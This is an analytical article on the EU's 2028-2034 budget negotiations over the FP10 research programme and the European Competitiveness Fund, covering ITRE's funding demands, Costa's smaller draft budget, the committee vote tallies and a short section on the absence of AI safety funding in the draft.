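Several MEPs want the fund to spread its money more evenly. Dan Barna of Renew, speaking for the regional development committee, called for geographical balance to be an "essential" criterion alongside excellence. Jana Nagyová of Patriots for Europe said that some countries have won little EU money in the past, but not because they lacked innovative potential. Parliament's budgetary control committee wants the fund to narrow "digital divides" and suggests considering partners from less developed innovation regions when proposals are equally good.

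Ehler told them that percentage targets were "not going to fly". He prefers giving seals of excellence to good projects that missed out on EU money, so that governments can pay for them from their national plans.

None of this would do much to spread gigafactories across the EU. Seven are planned for 27 member states, and a seal of excellence is little help to a government that cannot find the billions of euros needed to build its own. For a start-up in a country without a gigafactory, the rules on who can use the machines, and at what price, are likely to matter more than where they are.

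### AI safety

AI safety received little attention in either the debate or the draft. None of the MEPs whom Science|Business quotes from the May debate mentioned AI. The draft's digital chapter would fund cybersecurity and "trust technologies", but it has no budget line or objective for making AI systems safe or reliable. Nica expected other MEPs to propose between 10,000 and 15,000 amendments, and some MEPs may well have asked for such a budget line or objective.

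At least two organisations that work on AI risks, SaferAI and Pour Demain, contacted Ehler. He lists them among the many groups whose input he included, alongside DIGITALEUROPE, Cisco and the chipmaker Infineon. The list does not show what any of them asked for.

The rapporteurs, Ehler and Nica, also cut two passages that might have helped. One called for digital technologies that "reflect Union values" and safeguard the EU's security. The other would have let the digital window pay for implementing and enforcing EU law, which could have included the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI risks. They removed the same clause from the clean-technology and health windows, so the second cut was not aimed at AI.

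The draft would still allow funding for safety research without requiring it. A programme manager could open a call for better ways to test AI models, and Pillar II could support the same work. But a manager who has to show private investment would have little reason to pick research that no company can sell.

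## How large the budgets should be and where the talks stand

On 10 November 2026 ITRE asked for €25 billion more for FP10 and €30 billion more for the ECF than the Commission had proposed. Eleven days later António Costa, who chairs EU leaders' summits as president of the European Council, proposed an overall EU budget €204 billion smaller than the Commission's.

### The competing totals

The table gives each proposal in billions of euros. "About" marks a conversion that uses the Commission's assumed inflation of 2% a year.

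| Proposal | FP10, current prices | FP10, 2025 prices | ECF, current prices | ECF, 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, July 2025 | 175 | 154.9 | 234.3 | 207.3 |
| Ehler and Nica's draft, April 2026 | – | – | 257.7 | about 228 |
| Cypriot Council presidency, June 2026 | 167.9 | 148.6 | about 225 | 199.0 |
| ITRE, November 2026 | 200 | 177 | 264.35 | about 234 |

ITRE's demand for the ECF in 2025 prices is almost the same number as the Commission's proposal in current prices, so anyone who compares the two without adjusting for inflation will wrongly conclude that ITRE asked for no extra money.

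The Cypriot figures come from a "negotiating box", a draft deal in which the government holding the Council's rotating presidency puts numbers in square brackets for others to dispute. The Council's *Multiannual Financial Framework (MFF) 2028-2034* (2026) contains the box, and era.gv.at's *Presidency presents MFF negotiating box* (2026) gives the Horizon Europe amount in both price bases. The digital window would fall from €51.5 billion to about €49 billion in current prices. Agence Europe's *MFF 2028-2034* reports a "Competitiveness Fund" of €434 billion in the same box, but that sum includes Horizon Europe and probably the Innovation Fund.

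ITRE's totals match those that Parliament's Budgets Committee had chosen in April. Zilli and Lazarovici (2026), in *EU Parliament's Budgets Committee backs expanded EU budget*, report that this committee wanted €200 billion for Horizon Europe and an extra €30.05 billion for the ECF. ITRE's research figure is therefore €20 billion below the €220 billion that Ehler, its rapporteur, requested for FP10 in his draft, while its ECF figure is €6.65 billion above the rapporteurs' figure.

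Costa's draft is harder to place in the table because it is unclear whether its proposed increase accounts for inflation. Horizon Europe would receive 57% more than in the current budget, according to The Brussels Times' *Costa proposes EU funding shifts with spending hikes and revenue reforms* (2026). The current programme has roughly €93 billion, so a 57% increase would bring it to about €146 billion in current prices. If Costa had already corrected for inflation, the total would be closer to €168 billion, the Cypriot figure. The lower estimate looks likelier, because the budget commissioner, Piotr Serafin, responded to the draft by calling comparisons that ignore inflation "not convincing". The exact amounts for FP10 and the ECF under Costa's draft are unconfirmed.

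### The case for more money

MEPs base their research budget figure on Mario Draghi's 2024 report. Ehler said after the vote that Draghi had recommended €200 billion, and Ehler's political group, the EPP, titled its announcement *Parliament delivers on Draghi with €200bn Research Programme* (EPP Group, 2026).

Universities want the same amount. The seven associations behind EUA's October report call €200 billion a minimum, citing inflation, rising research costs and the programme's growing list of goals. The Guild's *Resilience must be built before crisis hits* (2026), a statement by the presidents of research-intensive universities, says that no single country can match the scale of the EU's research programme. Times Higher Education's *Horizon ‘needs €200 billion budget to invest in Europe’s future’* (2026) reports that university groups also launched a petition the day before ITRE voted.

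Some of the criticism has been strong for the sums involved. University groups called Cyprus's proposal to take €7 billion from Horizon Europe an "astonishing act of political incoherence", according to Times Higher Education's *EU would ‘regret’ Horizon Europe budget cuts ‘for years’* (2026). The proposal would still have left the budget about 80% above the current programme's, before adjusting for inflation. The groups have better grounds to complain about Costa's draft, which on the lower estimate would cut nearly €30 billion from the Commission's figure.

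The €200 billion figure has a respectable source in Draghi, but his argument doesn't show what the last €25 billion would buy. Neither the MEPs nor the university groups have based their case on a calculation of this. Their more general point, that research produces results slowly and suffers when budgets fluctuate, is easier to defend.

It also points to a less noticed clause in the Cypriot box, under which annual budgets could depart from a programme's seven-year total by up to 20%. For Horizon Europe that is about €34 billion in either direction, more than the difference between ITRE's figure and the Commission's. The university associations ask for a protected budget and predictable annual funding as well as a larger total, and this clause is a good reason to do so.

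### The case for less, and the fight over who loses

Governments that pay more into the EU budget than they receive, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, want a smaller total. Costa has tried to accommodate them with a draft that would raise national contributions only from 0.80% to 0.82% of gross national income (GNI) on average, according to EUalive's *Costa trims EU budget proposal by 10% to woo frugal states* (2026). Some of these governments have signalled that they may want further cuts.

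About 15 southern and eastern countries, including Italy, Spain and Poland, are defending cohesion policy, which supports poorer regions. They fear that research, defence and industry will grow at the expense of regional and farm spending. Cyprus denied favouring these countries and argued that cohesion, agriculture and fisheries were the only areas the Commission had cut in net terms.

The Cypriot box nevertheless made only small cuts to these areas. Agence Europe reports that the part of the budget containing regional and farm funds would shrink from €1,062 billion to €1,057 billion, about 0.5%. The part containing the ECF and Horizon Europe would lose around 3.9%. According to era.gv.at, the presidency considered national allocations particularly hard to cut. This makes political sense, because a finance minister can see exactly what the country would lose, while nobody knows in advance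 which country's universities will win research grants.

Germany wants a restrained total, but it also wants more of the money to go to defence, innovation and industry. The French policy institute IDDRI lists it among the governments that made modernising the budget a condition of any deal. Germany is therefore closer to ITRE than Spain or Poland is on how the budget should be divided.

News.at's *EU-Forschungsbudget* (2026) reports that after the Cypriot proposal, FORWIT, the Austrian government's research advisers, urged Austria to push for more science funding, even though the country is a net contributor to the EU budget.

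Costa has moved some way towards the net contributors without reversing the Cypriot priorities. His draft makes a modest further cut to cohesion and largely spares direct payments to farmers. EUalive reports larger cuts to competitiveness, defence and foreign spending, compared with the Commission's plan. Costa compares his draft with the 2021–2027 budget instead, and on that basis competitiveness spending would rise by 120%. Both can be true because the Commission had proposed an even larger increase.

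### The votes of 10 November

ITRE voted on the content of each text and, for the two regulations, on whether to open negotiations.

| Text | Position (for / against / abstaining) | Opening talks (for / against / abstaining) |
|---|---|---|
| ECF regulation | 61 / 13 / 12 | 56 / 26 / 4 |
| FP10 regulation | 67 / 1 / 18 | 65 / 18 / 2 |
| FP10 specific programme | 66 / 1 / 19 | No vote, as the Council decides alone |

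Only one member voted against the FP10 regulation and 18 abstained, but 18 voted against negotiating on it. Those 18 may be the same people who abstained, but the totals don't show how each member voted. On the ECF, twice as many members voted against negotiating as against the text.

The political groups that opposed the talks, and their reasons, are unconfirmed. In May, MEPs from the Left, the Greens and the European Conservatives and Reformists complained about control over the fund, which may have been a motive. But an MEP could also support a text and want the full Parliament to amend it before negotiations begin.

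### The flexibility reserve and the guarantee ceiling

ITRE's position on the ECF includes a "flexibility reserve" of €10.11 billion for unforeseen challenges, down from €16 billion in the rapporteurs' draft. The reserve partly addresses the Commission's complaint that fixed budget lines would leave the fund unable to react. If war or an export ban cut off supplies of an important material, for example, the EU could pay for a response without first taking money from AI or clean technology.

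A smaller reserve leaves more money for purposes named in the law. If the reserve counts towards the fund's total in both versions, ITRE added about €12.5 billion to those purposes compared with the draft. That would please MEPs who favour particular sectors, but it would leave the Commission with less flexibility than the rapporteurs had offered.

ITRE also wants to raise the ceiling on InvestEU guarantees from €70 billion to €150 billion. This ceiling limits how much the EU may guarantee, not how much it plans to spend. The Brussels Times mentions the increase alongside a housing proposal, but the €70 billion ceiling in the Commission's plan applies to all of InvestEU's EU-funded guarantees, not just those for housing.

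Raising the ceiling therefore costs nothing by itself. But at the 50% rate in the rapporteurs' draft, using all €150 billion would tie up €75 billion, more than a quarter of the whole ECF as ITRE wants it. The Commission's minimum of €17 billion would support only €34 billion of guarantees. Other EU programmes could contribute too, but most of the new ceiling would remain unusable without far more money to back the guarantees.

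### The limit set by the MFF

The European Council's *Multiannual Financial Framework* (2026) records that Costa presented his draft budget on 21 November. Its total is about €1.78 trillion in current prices, €204 billion less than the €1.985 trillion in the Commission's plan. Unless governments raise the total, the extra €55 billion that ITRE wants for its two programmes would have to come out of this smaller budget.

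The two institutions usually argue in shares of GNI. Leaving out repayment of the EU's pandemic debt, the figures are:

- 0.97% in Costa's draft
- 1.11% in the deal leaders made in 2020 for the current budget
- 1.15% in the Commission's proposal
- 1.27% in the position Parliament adopted in April 2026

Costa's draft would cut the budget, but part of the drop from 1.15% to 0.97% of GNI comes from a change in forecast. His percentage uses the Commission's autumn forecast, which appears to assume higher GNI than the forecast behind the 1.15%. On the older forecast, his draft would come to a little over 1%.

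The debt comes from NextGenerationEU, the recovery plan the EU borrowed for during the pandemic. Repayment starts in 2028. The Council of the European Union's June document sets aside €149.3 billion for repayments in 2025 prices, slightly more than the €148.6 billion for Horizon Europe. Parliament wants to put the repayments, worth 0.11% of GNI, on top of the budget so that they don't compete with programmes, though governments would still have to fund them. Spain and France have proposed rescheduling the debt, but as of June they had not persuaded Germany.

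New EU revenue could make a larger budget easier to accept. Costa proposes five sources, including a levy on large digital companies and part of the EU's carbon market income. Together with existing revenue, they could bring in about €60 billion a year. Parliament's negotiators welcomed the proposal but said it could not make up for the cuts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament clashes with Council over budget cuts in long-term plan* (2026). Costa is using the new revenue mainly to hold down national contributions, so it wouldn't automatically increase funding for ITRE's programmes.

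Siegfried Mureșan of the EPP, who leads Parliament's work on the MFF with Carla Tavares of the S&D, warned that Parliament's consent "should not be taken for granted". The EPP Group called Costa's draft "simply unacceptable" in *New EU budget proposal will hold Europe back* (2026). *MEPs warn Costa* (Euronews, 2026) reports that MEPs threatened to reject a deal with a 10% cut.

The threat is somewhat credible because the two lead negotiators come from two of the groups whose votes any majority would probably need. But MEPs are objecting to a draft, and it would be harder to reject a total that 27 governments had agreed. Rejection would delay the research money that MEPs are trying to increase, and many would come under pressure from their own parties at home. The threat seems more likely to lead to a somewhat larger budget than to the full 1.27% Parliament wants.

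### Where the talks stand in early December

The full Parliament endorsed the negotiating mandates for Horizon Europe and the ECF in the week of 23 November, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs slam proposed EU budget as “weaker position for a weaker union”* (2026). The article gives no vote totals. There may have been no vote, since Parliament's rules allow a committee's mandate to pass without one if too few MEPs ask for it.

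Trilogues have probably not begun on either law, and no start has been confirmed. The Brussels Times reports that governments still have to add overall funding levels to their June position on Horizon Europe before talks can start. Mureșan said in April that trilogues would not begin until the amounts were certain.

Leaders therefore have to settle the MFF total and its division among policies first. How much they are willing to spend will depend partly on their positions on debt repayment and new revenue. It will also depend on the rebates that Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden, Austria and Denmark receive on their contributions, an issue the Cypriot negotiating box left open.

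Costa planned to discuss his draft with leaders at a special summit on 26 and 27 November and hoped for a deal at the regular December summit. The outcome of the November meeting is unconfirmed. Just before that meeting, EUalive wrote that an agreement this year was uncertain.

The universities want the first FP10 calls to open in January 2028, less than 13 months away. Work programmes take so long to prepare that the Commission may have to start drafting them before it knows the budget or the rules.
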